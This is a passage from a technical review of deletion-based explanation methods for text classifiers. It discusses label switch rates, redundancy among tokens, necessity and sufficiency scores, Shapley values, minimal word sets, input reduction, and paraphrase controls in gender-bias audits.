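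Researchers tested how much input-marginalization scores depend on the classifier by giving its final layer random weights. If the scores reflect the classifier, they should change a lot. The scores for "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero with three different sets of random weights. Over all SST-2 tokens, 62% of input-marginalization scores changed sign, compared with 71% of deletion scores. Input marginalization is therefore less sensitive to the classifier than deletion is, but still considerably sensitive to it.

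A score near zero is wrong as a measure of whether the classifier depends on the token, since the classifier could rely on "hot" alone and the score would hide this. But it correctly measures what the token adds to what a reader could guess from the rest of the sentence. It also fits the definition of a token's true effect that Pham and colleagues start from, in which a realistic removal averages over plausible texts. With a perfect language model, input marginalization calculates exactly that average, so their objection to the scores of predictable words also applies to their own definition.

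### How much damage does one deletion do?

To explain why realism helped so little, Pham and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell after different edits. The last row shows the result of deleting about half of the tokens at random, as LIME does.

| Edit | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
| One token replaced using BERT | 2.20 | 4.86 | 0.24 |
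| Many tokens deleted (LIME) | 16.38 | 25.74 | 17.85 |

The figures are drops in percentage points. Deleting one token does little harm on average, and replacing it instead reduces the drop by at most 1.3 points. Deleting many tokens does much more damage, and realistic replacements did help in that case. Pham and colleagues modified LIME so that BERT replaced the deleted tokens. When they retrained the classifier without the 30% of tokens ranked most important, accuracy was 70.8% with the modified version's rankings and 77.5% with the original's, so the modified version had found more informative words. However, it did not agree any better than the original with the words that people marked as important.

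The accuracy drop is a lower bound on the switch rate. If $a$ is the share of texts whose label goes from right to wrong and $b$ the share that goes from wrong to right, the drop is $a - b$, while the switch rate is at least $a + b$. With three classes, a label can also go from one wrong class to another, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

The original accuracy gives an upper bound on the switch rate, because only labels that were wrong can become right. On SST, 12.17% of the labels were wrong. If deletions corrected all of them, $b$ would be 12.17%, $a$ would be 15.69%, and the switch rate would be 27.9%. The same calculation gives a range of 4.9% to 23.1% on e-SNLI and 1.1% to 62.9% on MultiRC, counting each text equally. The upper ends are unrealistic, since deletions rarely correct every mistake. But on MultiRC, where the classifier was wrong on 31% of the examples, the switch rate could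 still be far above 1.1%.

Even a truly low switch rate would only partly answer the objection. It would show that most shortened texts keep their labels despite the damage, but not that the few switches come from lost meaning. If 4% of deletions switch the label and broken grammar causes half of those switches, the classifier is robust overall, but half the switches are misleading. Settling this requires control edits, such as paraphrases, to measure how often labels switch for reasons other than lost meaning.

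### Classifiers trained to accept masks

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, apply the idea of training on incomplete texts. They leave half of the texts in each training batch complete. For each of the others, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random. A text with a single mask is then a normal input, which it is not for a model trained in the usual way. BERT-style models see masks on about 12% to 15% of tokens during pretraining but are likely to forget how to handle masks during fine-tuning.

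Madsen and colleagues also test whether the masked texts are in-distribution, which earlier studies had assumed. They record the model's internal values on randomly masked validation texts, then check whether the values for texts masked according to an explanation fall in the usual range. A low p-value indicates that the masked texts are out-of-distribution, but the test can't prove that they are in-distribution.

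With RoBERTa models on 16 datasets, they compared nine ways of calculating importance scores. They masked the top-ranked tokens step by step, recalculated the scores after each step, and counted a method as faithful if performance fell further than with random masking. Methods that mask tokens to calculate their scores were generally more faithful than gradient methods. Pham and colleagues' warning also applies here, because those methods use the same operation as the test. They keep this advantage even when the model is trained on masked text so that masking no longer damages the input.

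Training on masked texts with their original labels also affects what a switch means. Ideally, a model trained this way should respond to a mask by predicting the label as well as it can from the remaining words. That prediction is the average over everything the hidden word could have been, which is the quantity input marginalization estimates. So in the ideal case, masking a predictable word again has almost no effect, but the small effect now comes from the classifier itself rather than from a separate language model used to compute the score.

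As with the training condition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), only people who control the training can use this approach, and the experimenter has to remove tokens the same way they were removed in training.

### Generative models and fluent rewrites

Many generative models classify texts without fine-tuning for the task. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) compared two versions of the small model Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned for the task and one with only general training to follow instructions. They used each of three explanation methods to choose tokens in SST-2 texts, then changed 10% to 50% of the tokens. They counted a changed text as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower likelihood than it assigned to 99% of the original texts.

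| Edit | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Unknown token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Attention masking | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Fluent rewrite by another model | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

For the fine-tuned model, hardly any edited text counted as unusual. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take this as a sign that fine-tuned models are resilient to such edits, but they also cite earlier work showing that fine-tuning makes models worse at recognizing unusual text. Damage to the text may still change the label when the model fails to recognize the text as unusual, so the low rates don't guarantee that a label switch shows the token mattered.

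For the instruction-tuned model, replacing tokens with symbols such as the mask was much worse than deleting them. Hase and colleagues found the reverse for BERT, whose original training included masks. The safest way to remove a token therefore depends on the model. These rates come from edits to at least a tenth of the tokens, so a single deletion in a long text should do less harm. Gemma-2b is also far smaller than the generative models people now use, so the rates may not carry over to them.

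Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh propose using the fluent rewrites to test token rankings. They mask the top-ranked 10% of tokens and ask a second language model to fill the gaps so that the text fits the other label. If the classifier's label doesn't switch, they mask another 10%, up to half of the text. A better ranking should switch the label with fewer masks. On SST-2, with one of the rewriting models, switching the fine-tuned classifier's label required masking 33.5% of the tokens with a gradient ranking and 44.6% with a random one. The gap was much smaller for the instruction-tuned classifier, at 41.4% against 44.8%, and on news topics no method consistently beat random.

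For the fine-tuned model, explanation methods ranked in a similar order whether the experimenters deleted, masked or rewrote tokens. The rankings for the instruction-tuned model were similar only across the different models used to rewrite tokens. Testing such a model with only one operation could therefore favor an explanation method that would rank lower under another.

Fluent rewriting avoids broken text, but the second model is given the target label. It can replace "great" with "terrible", which adds evidence for the other label. A switch therefore shows that changing the text at those positions is enough to reverse the prediction, but not that the original prediction depended on the words that were replaced, which is what deletion tests.

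## What does it mean when no single deletion switches the label?

A text can keep its label after every single-token deletion, even though the classifier based that label on words in the text. One reason is a wide logit margin, which a single deletion can shrink without switching the label. Another is redundancy, where several tokens support the same label and the rest are enough to keep it when any one is deleted. In both cases, the lack of a switch doesn't show that the deleted token is unimportant.

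### Two words that do the same job

Suppose only two words in a review affect the logit. Let $a$ be 1 if the first word is present and 0 if it isn't, and define $b$ the same way for the second. The table shows three invented classifiers that each give the full review ($a = b = 1$) a logit of 2, and so a positive label.

| Logit $z$ | Logit after deleting either word | Logit after deleting both | Effect of deleting one | Effect of deleting both |
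|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3\max(a, b) - 1$ | 2 (positive) | −1 (negative) | 0 | 3 |
| $1.5a + 1.5b - 1$ | 0.5 (positive) | −1 (negative) | 1.5 | 3 |
| $3ab - 1$ | −1 (negative) | −1 (negative) | 3 | 3 |

Suppose a classifier assigns "excellent" and "superb" a value of 1 when present and 0 when absent, and labels a text positive if the maximum of the two values is 1. If a text contains both words, deleting one leaves the maximum at 1, so the label stays the same. Deleting both switches the label. A single-token deletion test would therefore give both words a score of zero, although the classifier uses no other words.

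The formula with the product fits a phrase such as "not bad", which is positive only as a whole. Deleting either word removes everything the phrase contributes, so each deletion lowers the logit by 3 and switches the label. The two effects add up to 6, but deleting both words lowers the logit by only 3, because the first deletion already removes the phrase's whole contribution.

The gap between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects measures how the two words interact:

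$$I_{ab} = d_{ab} - (d_a + d_b)$$

Here $d_{ab}$ is the effect of deleting both words. The interaction is 3 for the maximum, 0 for the sum and −3 for the product. It is positive when one word can substitute for the other and negative when each word's effect depends on the other being present.

The maximum and the sum give the same label to every version of the review, since both are positive as long as one of the words remains. They differ only in their logits. Under the sum, deleting one word lowers the logit by 1.5, which shows that the word contributes even though the label doesn't switch. Under the maximum, either word can replace the other, so deleting one leaves the logit unchanged, and recording logits helps only if both words are deleted.

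Durrett calls this problem saturation in the lecture slides *Interpretability*. In the slides' example, a model labels the sentence "that movie was not great, in fact it was terrible!" negative with a probability of 0.97. Deleting "not" lowers the probability only to 0.8, because "terrible" remains. Deleting both words switches the label to positive. Repetition has the same effect, because deleting one "great" from a review that contains two leaves the other in place.

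### Necessary and sufficient tokens

Single-token deletion tests whether a token is necessary for a label, meaning that the label fails without it. It doesn't test whether the token is sufficient, meaning that it secures the label whatever the other tokens are. With the maximum, each word is sufficient, so neither is necessary in the full review, and deleting just one doesn't switch the label. With the product, both words are necessary and neither is sufficient.

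Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, define both as probabilities over texts similar to the original. Suppose that the original has token $a$ in position $i$ and gets label $y$. Then

$$\text{necessity} = P\left(f(c_{i \leftarrow a'}) \neq y \mid c_i = a,\ f(c) = y\right)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = P\left(f(c_{i \leftarrow a}) = y \mid c_i = a',\ f(c) \neq y\right)$$

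where $f$ is the classifier, $c$ is a similar text, $a'$ is some other token, and the arrow means that the experimenter puts the token after it into position $i$. Necessity is the chance that replacing the token destroys the label. Sufficiency is the chance that inserting the token creates it.

We can calculate necessity and sufficiency for the invented classifiers by letting $c$ range over the four possible reviews, with equal weight, and treating deletion as the replacement. With the maximum, two positive reviews contain the first word. Deleting it switches the label of the review that lacks the second word, but not of the review that has both, so its necessity is 0.5. Its sufficiency is 1. With the product, its necessity is 1 and its sufficiency is 0.5. A single-token deletion test uses only the complete review, where the word's necessity is 0 with the maximum and 1 with the product.

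For real texts, Balkır and colleagues estimate the two scores in three steps.

1. Mask many random sets of tokens. For necessity the sets include the token under study, and for sufficiency they leave it out.
2. Fill the gaps with a version of the language model GPT-2 that they trained on neutral text, so that the new words are unlikely to be hateful themselves.
3. Run the classifier on the results. Necessity reflects how often the label changes, with more weight on texts in which few tokens were replaced. Sufficiency reflects how often the label survives, with more weight on texts in which few original tokens remain.

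The necessity score uses about 100 altered texts for each token. Many of these texts alter other tokens too, so the score can detect a redundant word that single-token deletion would miss.

They applied the method to six BERT classifiers that detect hate speech. The classifiers were trained on three datasets, each with one set of labels for hate speech and another for abusive language in general. The test sentences were explicitly hateful, such as "I hate [IDENTITY]", with "women" or "Muslims" in the gap. In a good hate speech classifier, the group's name should be necessary for the hate speech label, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but not sufficient, since just mentioning a group is not hateful.

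The table gives the average scores for "Muslims", along with the share of neutral or positive sentences about Muslims that each classifier wrongly flagged. SHAP is a widely used tool that approximates Shapley values.

| Training data and labels | Necessity | Sufficiency | SHAP | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 78% |
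| Davidson, hate | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 96% |

The only classifier with a low sufficiency score for "Muslims" is also the only one that flagged fewer than half of the harmless sentences. Its necessity score is as high as the Vidgen abuse classifier's, which flagged 96% of them. A deletion test on hateful sentences would therefore be a poor way to find this bias.

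Necessity scores predicted a different mistake, flagging abuse of individuals or objects. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity scores for both groups' names, and it flagged 72% of sentences that abused an individual and 37% of those that abused an object, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". The Vidgen hate classifier had the highest scores and flagged none of either kind.

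A word can become unnecessary when a neighboring word is enough to produce the label. In "These women disgust me so much", "disgust" had a necessity of 0.96 for the Founta hate classifier. When "Muslims" replaced "women", the necessity of "disgust" fell to 0.2, while "Muslims" scored 1 on both necessity and sufficiency. The low score for "disgust" is accurate, because the name of the group was enough for the hate label. But someone who saw only that score might conclude that the classifier doesn't respond to "disgust".

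As with other replacement methods, the new words can themselves affect the label, so the necessity scores may be too high. For example, one replacement turned a sentence that called a group "the dumbest people" into "I don't believe that American people are the dumbest people."

### What sufficiency scores measure

The sufficiency score in ERASER measures how much a label's probability drops when the model sees only the rationale. The drop is supposed to be small when the rationale is informative. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested this on four small language models, including BERT and ModernBERT, using human rationales from six datasets. They measured the drop for the correct label.

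Kamp and colleagues found signs that classifiers do better on texts with high scores, the opposite of what we would expect if low scores marked informative rationales. They compared the tenth of texts with the highest scores to the tenth with the lowest, using classifiers that had also been trained on the rationales. BERT's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the high-scoring texts in the dataset where the rationales had helped most, and 15 points higher where they had helped least. For ModernBERT, the differences were only 1 and −7 points.

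They conclude that the score measures the influence of the words outside the rationale, and rename it "contextual impact". In one film review, the classifier gave the rationale "the greatest family-oriented" a higher probability of being positive than the full text, because the remaining words lowered that probability. The same three words would look less sufficient if the rest of the review had also praised the film.

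However, part of the pattern follows from the definition of the score. In a two-class task, when the classifier gets a text wrong, it assigns the correct label a probability below 0.5, so the loss can't exceed 0.5 and only texts it classifies correctly can have the highest scores. The finding is therefore better evidence that the score is hard to interpret on its own than that informative rationales lead to mistakes. It also shows that keeping only a few tokens, like deleting only one, tests those tokens in one context.

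### What a Shapley value averages away

Shapley values avoid depending on one context by averaging over all of them. Imagine starting with no tokens and adding them one at a time, in every possible order. A token's Shapley value is the average change in the score when its turn comes:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \left[ s(S \cup \{i\}) - s(S) \right]$$

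Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ tokens, $S$ is a set that doesn't contain token $i$, and $s(S)$ is the score of the text with only the tokens in $S$. The deletion effect is the term in this sum where $S$ contains every other token. Its weight in the average is $1/n$, or 1/20 for a 20-token text.

Two words can be added in only two orders. Under the maximum, a word raises the logit by 3 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second. Under the product, the reverse is true. Under the sum, it adds 1.5 either way. The average over the two orders is 1.5 in all three cases.

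This is better than single-token deletion at finding redundant words, since the words under the maximum get 1.5 instead of zero. But we can't tell from a value of 1.5 whether deleting the word would switch the label, whether the word would be enough by itself, or whether it needs another word. The individual terms contain that information, but it is lost when they are averaged.

In Balkır and colleagues' results, "Muslims" had nearly equal SHAP values, 0.39 and 0.37, in the abuse classifiers trained on the Founta and Davidson data, but one classifier flagged 78% of the harmless sentences and the other 22%. The word's sufficiency scores, 0.82 and 0.41, did show the difference. For "women", however, the three classifiers with the highest SHAP values were also the three that flagged the most harmless sentences.

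### The smallest set of words that switches the label

When no single deletion switches the label, an experimenter can delete several words at once. Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, define an explanation as a set of words $E$ whose joint removal switches the label, while removing only some of them does not:

$$\hat{y}(x_{-E}) \neq \hat{y}(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{y}(x_{-E'}) = \hat{y}(x) \ \text{for every } E' \subsetneq E$$

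Under the maximum, the only such set contains both words, while the product gives two sets of one word each. Such sets are called minimal because they contain no unnecessary words, but the same text can have minimal sets of different sizes. One web page in the study had a minimal set of four words and others of six.

A document with 100 different words has 4,950 pairs of words, 161,700 sets of three and more than 75 million sets of five, so Martens and Provost use the classifier's score to choose which sets to try. Their search method is called SEDC (Search for Explanations for Document Classification).

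1. Delete each word by itself, at every place where it occurs. Any word that switches the label is an explanation.
2. From the sets that haven't switched the label, choose the one whose deletion moved the score furthest toward a switch.
3. Enlarge this set by one word in every possible way, skipping any set that contains an explanation already found.
4. Run the classifier on each result. Record the sets that switch the label and keep the others as candidates.
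5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, up to 30 times.

If the classifier is linear and has two classes, the first explanation SEDC finds is as small as any other. Each word contributes a fixed amount to the score, and SEDC deletes the words with the largest contributions first, so no other set with the same number of words can lower the score further.

This guarantee doesn't hold when words interact. If we add a weak third word to the classifier with the maximum, it becomes $z = 3\max(a, b) + 0.5c - 1$. Redundancy causes the same problem here as in the single-token test, because deleting either important word alone doesn't change $z$. SEDC therefore starts with the weak word and ends up deleting all three. A further check can then discard the weak word, since deleting the other two is enough to switch the label. But in a text with more than 30 weak words, SEDC could use up its 30 rounds on them and never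 delete the two important words together.

Martens and Provost tested SEDC on web pages that classifiers had labeled as adult content in order to keep advertisements off them. The classifiers were support vector machines, a type common before neural networks became dominant, and they treated each page as an unordered collection of words.

| Classifier | Pages with an explanation of at most 30 words | Average size of the smallest explanation | Average time to find the first |
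|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 84% | 15.1 words | 3 seconds |
| Nonlinear | 82% | 11.1 words | 169 seconds |

A single deletion can reveal little about such pages. Even the smallest explanation for a typical page had more than ten words, so deleting any single word left the label unchanged. For about one page in six, SEDC found no explanation within 30 words. Martens and Provost attribute this to pages having many weak pieces of evidence or many strong ones.

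Pages usually had several explanations, which Martens and Provost take as a sign of "substantial redundancy in the evidence". In the linear classifier, this redundancy means that the pages contained more evidence than the label required. It can't be the kind in the formula with the maximum, because words don't interact in a linear classifier.

Deleting sets of words can also expose mistakes that single deletions miss. The linear classifier wrongly labeled one page as adult content. Deleting both "searches" and "airline" switched the label, but deleting either word alone did not. Explanations averaged 9.2 words for pages wrongly labeled as adult content and 15.3 words for pages correctly labeled that way.

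Later work also uses minimal sets. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* defines them in nearly the same way, and Garreau (2023) presents FRED, a method that looks for the smallest set of words whose removal most influences the prediction.

### When almost every word can go

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, search instead for deletions that leave the prediction unchanged. Their procedure, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the word with the smallest deletion effect, recalculating the effects each time, for as long as the prediction stays the same. They estimate the effects from gradients to save time and use beam search to look for the shortest text that keeps the prediction.

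They applied input reduction to neural networks for three tasks: answering questions about a passage (SQuAD), answering questions about an image (VQA), and judging whether a second sentence follows from a first (SNLI). They shortened only the question or the second sentence and left the passage, image or first sentence unchanged. They showed crowd workers the original and shortened inputs for 200 examples per task.

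| Task | Average words left | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.3 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| VQA | 2.3 | 76.1 | 40.6 |
| SNLI, entailment | 1.5 (all SNLI labels) | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, neutral | – | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| SNLI, contradiction | – | 76.2 | 60.6 |

The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which give credit for partly correct answers. The shortening was designed to leave the models' predictions unchanged. In one example, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in its original answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

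Another question was where the Broncos practiced for the Super Bowl, and the passage named both teams' practice sites. Deleting "Broncos" makes the question unanswerable, but the model gave the same answer with about the same confidence. Feng and colleagues point out that a deletion test correctly gives the word a low score here. The fault is in the model, which doesn't need the word that a reader would need most. An unchanged label can therefore indicate a problem with the model when the deleted word should have mattered.

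They also warn that single deletions reveal such a fault only if it appears at the first step. Importance can change abruptly as words are removed. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one other word was deleted.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because ordinary training doesn't teach a model to assign low confidence to meaningless fragments. When they trained the models to be less confident on shortened inputs, accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed, and the average shortened SQuAD question kept 5.0 words instead of 2.3. But some fragments may carry real statistical cues from the training data. On shortened SNLI sentences, a second model with a different design made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, far above chance for three labels.

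The results show that an unchanged label is weak evidence that the remaining text justifies it. But the models tested predate the transformers researchers use now, and a shortened text is far more damaged than one with a single deletion, so the results don't show that today's classifiers can do without nearly every word.

In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) argue against concluding that a model didn't use a word because it gives the same answer without it, a mistake they call hindsight bias. As a demonstration, they trained a small network to decide whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the shortest input with the same answer always ends with a single 8. But the network was right more than 99% of the time, which it couldn't have been without counting both digits.

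In a sequence with five 8s and two 1s, no single deletion changes the answer. Deleting any three of the 8s does change it, so there are ten different minimal sets of deletions. Keeping one 8 and deleting everything else preserves the answer. These three tests suggest that zero, three, or one of the digits matter, respectively, although the network counted all seven.

De Cao and colleagues instead train a second network to predict, from the first network's internal states, which tokens the first network can ignore. In the counting task, this method kept all the digits the network had to count. Researchers know which tokens matter in that task, which they rarely do for a real classifier.

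### Following up a missing switch

If deleting a token doesn't switch the label, we can conclude only that the classifier doesn't need that token to produce the label while all the others are present. The change in the classifier's score and the results of deleting some tokens together can help explain why.

| Reason for the missing switch | Effect of deleting the token alone | Effect of deleting it with other tokens |
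|---|---|---|
| The token supports the label, but the margin is wider than its effect | Positive | Grows as other supporting tokens go, until the label switches |
| Another token can replace it | Close to zero | Large when both are gone |
| The token opposes the label | Negative | Usually offsets part of the effect of deleting supporting tokens |
| The classifier doesn't use the token | Close to zero | Adds nothing, whichever tokens go with it |

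To tell a redundant token from an unused one, the experimenter has to find another token that can substitute for it. Synonyms and repeated words are obvious candidates. Deleting every pair of tokens takes 190 more runs for a 20-token text and 44,850 for a 300-token passage. This would still miss a word with two substitutes, because deleting any pair leaves the third word in place. To prove that a token in a 20-token text never affects the output, whichever other tokens are deleted, the experimenter would have to compare the text with and without it for all 524,288 subsets of the other 19 tokens.

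Testing a specific suspicion takes much less computation. Durrett describes a model that answered "yes" when asked whether two films were both documentaries. An explanation method highlighted the word "documentary" in each film's description, which suggested that the model relied on both. Changing either "documentary" to "romance" left the answer at "yes", but that could have meant the other word was enough. The answer was still "yes" after both were changed, so the model wasn't relying on either description to identify the film's genre.

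## What should a switch rate be compared with, and when is a change in score better?

A switch rate should be compared with the rate from a control edit, which shows how often labels switch for reasons unrelated to the token under test. Suppose that deleting "she" from job applications switches 6% of a classifier's labels. If deleting other pronouns from the same applications also switches about 6%, the result for "she" is weak evidence that the classifier responds to gender. If deleting them switches only 0.5%, gender is a much more likely reason.

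### Choosing a control edit

Different controls account for different causes of a label switch.

| Control edit | What its switch rate measures |
|---|---|
| Running the same text again | Randomness in the model's output, which is zero for a deterministic classifier |
| Paraphrasing without changing the meaning | Sensitivity to wording |
| Deleting a random token | Damage from deletion, plus the importance of an average token |
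| Deleting a random token of the same word class and similar frequency | The same, for tokens that resemble the one under test |

The last control is the closest match for a deletion test. Word class affects how much a deletion damages the grammar. Rare words often split into several tokens and tend to carry more information than common ones. Both deletions should be made in the same text so that they start from the same logit margin.

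Pairing also makes the comparison more sensitive. In a set of 1,000 texts, deleting the target token might switch 60 labels and deleting the control token 45. If 30 texts switch under both deletions, another 30 switch only for the target and 15 only for the control. Only those 45 texts help distinguish the two deletions. If the deletions were equally likely to cause a switch, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 15 would occur about 4% of the time.

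A closely matched control can hide a word's importance. In a film review, the control for "superb" might be "moving", which is also evidence for a positive label. The comparison then tests whether "superb" matters more than another adjective in the review, and both words could matter a great deal. Adding a control that deletes a random token helps to detect this. A short text may also contain no good match. An October 2026 search found no study that matches control deletions on both frequency and word class, so the best evidence on controls comes from a different kind of edit.

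### Gender swaps and paraphrases

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested whether language models change their answers to medical questions when the patient's gender changes. They used 919 multiple-choice questions about diagnosis, leaving out those where gender was clinically relevant. In one version of each question, they swapped all the gendered words, such as "he" and "she". In another, they had a language model paraphrase one random sentence, changing about the same share of tokens as the swap.

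| Model | Answers switched by the gender swap | Answers switched by the paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |

The smaller model's excess over the control is about seven questions, which could easily be chance, but the larger model does show a small excess. Without the control, 14.9% would look like strong evidence of gender bias.

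Every edit changes the wording of the prompt as well as the feature being tested. After a gender swap, the model may be responding to the patient's gender or to the new words. Yang and colleagues connect this to a problem in causal inference, where an effect is poorly defined if the same treatment comes in several versions with different outcomes. The paraphrase serves as a control by estimating the effect of changing the wording alone.

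We can't treat the difference of 0.8 points as the share of answers that depend on gender. The swap and the paraphrase may change the answers to different questions, so even equal switch rates could have different causes. The control helps us assess the general claim that the model is especially sensitive to gender, but it doesn't invalidate individual results. If a patient's diagnosis changed after a gender swap, the swap caused that change, and the patient may have good reason to complain.

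Yang and colleagues then repeated a published study that had used 100 patient descriptions and had reported that gender and writing style influenced models more than they influenced clinicians. The models answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed resources such as lab tests. The four edits were swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colorful language such as exclamations. Yang and colleagues compared each edit with the paraphrase control on each question, using two Llama models and five measures of change, for a total of 120 tests. Only 5 were significant after correction for multiple testing. All 5 were for colorful language on the smaller model, and none involved gender.

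Their other controls gave different results. When they compared the edits with the model's own variation between repeated runs, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed an effect, but 12 of these 14 showed none under the paraphrase control. The third control added an irrelevant sentence about a family member. It made the style edits look far more important, partly because it changed fewer tokens. On the home-management question, colorful language switched 26 percentage points more answers than this sentence did, but only 17 points more than a paraphrase of matching size.

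Larger edits switch more answers even when they preserve the meaning. On the home-management question, the switch rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of paraphrased tokens rose from 5% to 60%. A control that changes less of the text than the edit under test will therefore exaggerate that edit's effect, and a control that changes more will hide it.

The null results don't prove that gender has no effect. With 100 descriptions, the tests could have missed real effects. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that paraphrases can alter the meaning of a clinical text. If they do, the control switches too many answers, and the gender edit has to switch even more to show an effect.

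### What carries over to deletion

These edits substitute words in prompts rather than delete them, so the 14% rate is no guide to how often a deletion should switch a label. A paraphrase is also a poor control for a deletion because it keeps the information and usually the grammar, while a deletion can lose both. Deleting even an unimportant word might therefore switch more labels than paraphrasing does.

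The design applies to single-token deletion better than the numbers do. Edits are easy to match in size because each one removes one token. If the experimenter deletes whole words, the control word should have the same number of tokens as the deleted word.

It also helps to check that the comparison can detect a known effect. Yang and colleagues asked their models "Is this patient male?" before and after the gender swap. The answer switched for 87% of patients with the smaller model and 96% with the larger one, far more than with a paraphrase. When they instead raised the patient's age by one year, which should not affect the answer, the switch rate was no higher than with the paraphrase. In a deletion test, an experimenter could plant a token that determines the label and check that deleting it switches the label more often than deleting a control token.

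### What a switch leaves out

In a two-class model, a label switch shows only that the deletion effect exceeded the logit margin. If the margin is 2, the label switches for effects of 2.1 and 10 but not for effects of 1.9 and −3.

*Compared to What?* gives an example of what this loses. Yang and colleagues had two Qwen models classify biographies from the Bias-in-Bios dataset as those of professors or nurses, and scored each biography by the logit for "professor" minus the logit for "nurse". They swapped the gendered words in 4,472 biographies and estimated that changing a biography from male to female shifted the score toward "nurse" by an average of about 0.5 in both models, in line with the stereotype.

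Few labels switched, because the scores had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20. In the larger model, the switch rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher for the gender swap than for the paraphrase, a difference of about 31 biographies. This was still statistically significant because there were so many biographies. On a second set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's excess switch rate was no longer significant (p = 0.093), but the effect was still detectable with measures based on probabilities.

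One of those measures was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the class probabilities before and after an edit:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_k P_k \log_2 \frac{P_k}{M_k} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_k Q_k \log_2 \frac{Q_k}{M_k}$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of probabilities and $M$ is their average. The divergence is 0 when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the divergence is about 0.02 and the switch indicator is 0.

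Yang and colleagues also ran simulations that added random changes of known size to the logits of real patient descriptions. In one typical condition with moderate effects, the divergences detected the change almost every time, while the switch rate detected it hardly more often than the 5% expected from false alarms. The simulation probably overstates this gap for most classifiers, which always return the most likely label. The simulation drew each label at random according to its probability, which adds noise to the switch rate.

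A divergence has no direction, so it can't show whether the edit favored "professor" or "nurse". The deletion effect has a sign, so it is more useful for testing a specific suspicion. Scores need controls as much as switches do. In another reanalysis by Yang and colleagues, of high-stakes decisions about people, changing a person's demographic details moved the log-odds by up to 1.0, but the effect was not significantly larger than that of a paraphrase in any of 14 comparisons.

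### Logits or probabilities?

Changes in probability keep the size and direction of the effect, but they depend heavily on the probability before deletion. The table shows a deletion that lowers the logit by 2.0 in four different texts.

| Logit before | Logit after | Probability lost | Label switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.46 | yes |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | no |
| 4 | 2 | 0.10 | no |
| 8 | 6 | 0.002 | no |

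For a small deletion effect $d$, the loss of probability is approximately

$$\Delta p \approx p(1 - p)\, d$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and is close to zero when $p$ is near 0 or 1. A change in probability therefore gives more weight to texts near the decision boundary, as a label switch does, but more gradually.

In a two-class model, leave-one-out ranks the tokens of a single text the same way on the logit and probability scales. All the deletions start from the same logit, and a larger drop in the logit always means a larger drop in the probability. The rankings can differ between scales when they compare tokens from different texts, or when an explanation method averages effects over different subsets of the tokens, as Shapley-value methods do.

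A large change in logits can make little practical difference. A fall in probability from 0.99999 to 0.999 hardly matters to anyone who uses the prediction, but it is about 4.6 in logits, the same as a fall from 0.90 to 0.08. A change in logits is the better measure of how much evidence the classifier lost, while a change in probability is closer to what the user sees.

### An audit on both scales

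*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) scores deletions by the change in both log-odds and probability. The paper audits decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers without generating text. In one illustration, a hospital note contains two warning signs, either of which would justify urgent care. Deleting one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943.

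The audit compares five rankings of the words in 100 inputs to a small model, Tev1-0.8B. The tasks are judging whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI) and deciding how urgently a patient needs care (triage). The audit deletes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averages the loss, so its results do not apply to single-token deletion. KernelSHAP approximates Shapley values from probabilities, and S1-SHAP applies the same method to log-odds.

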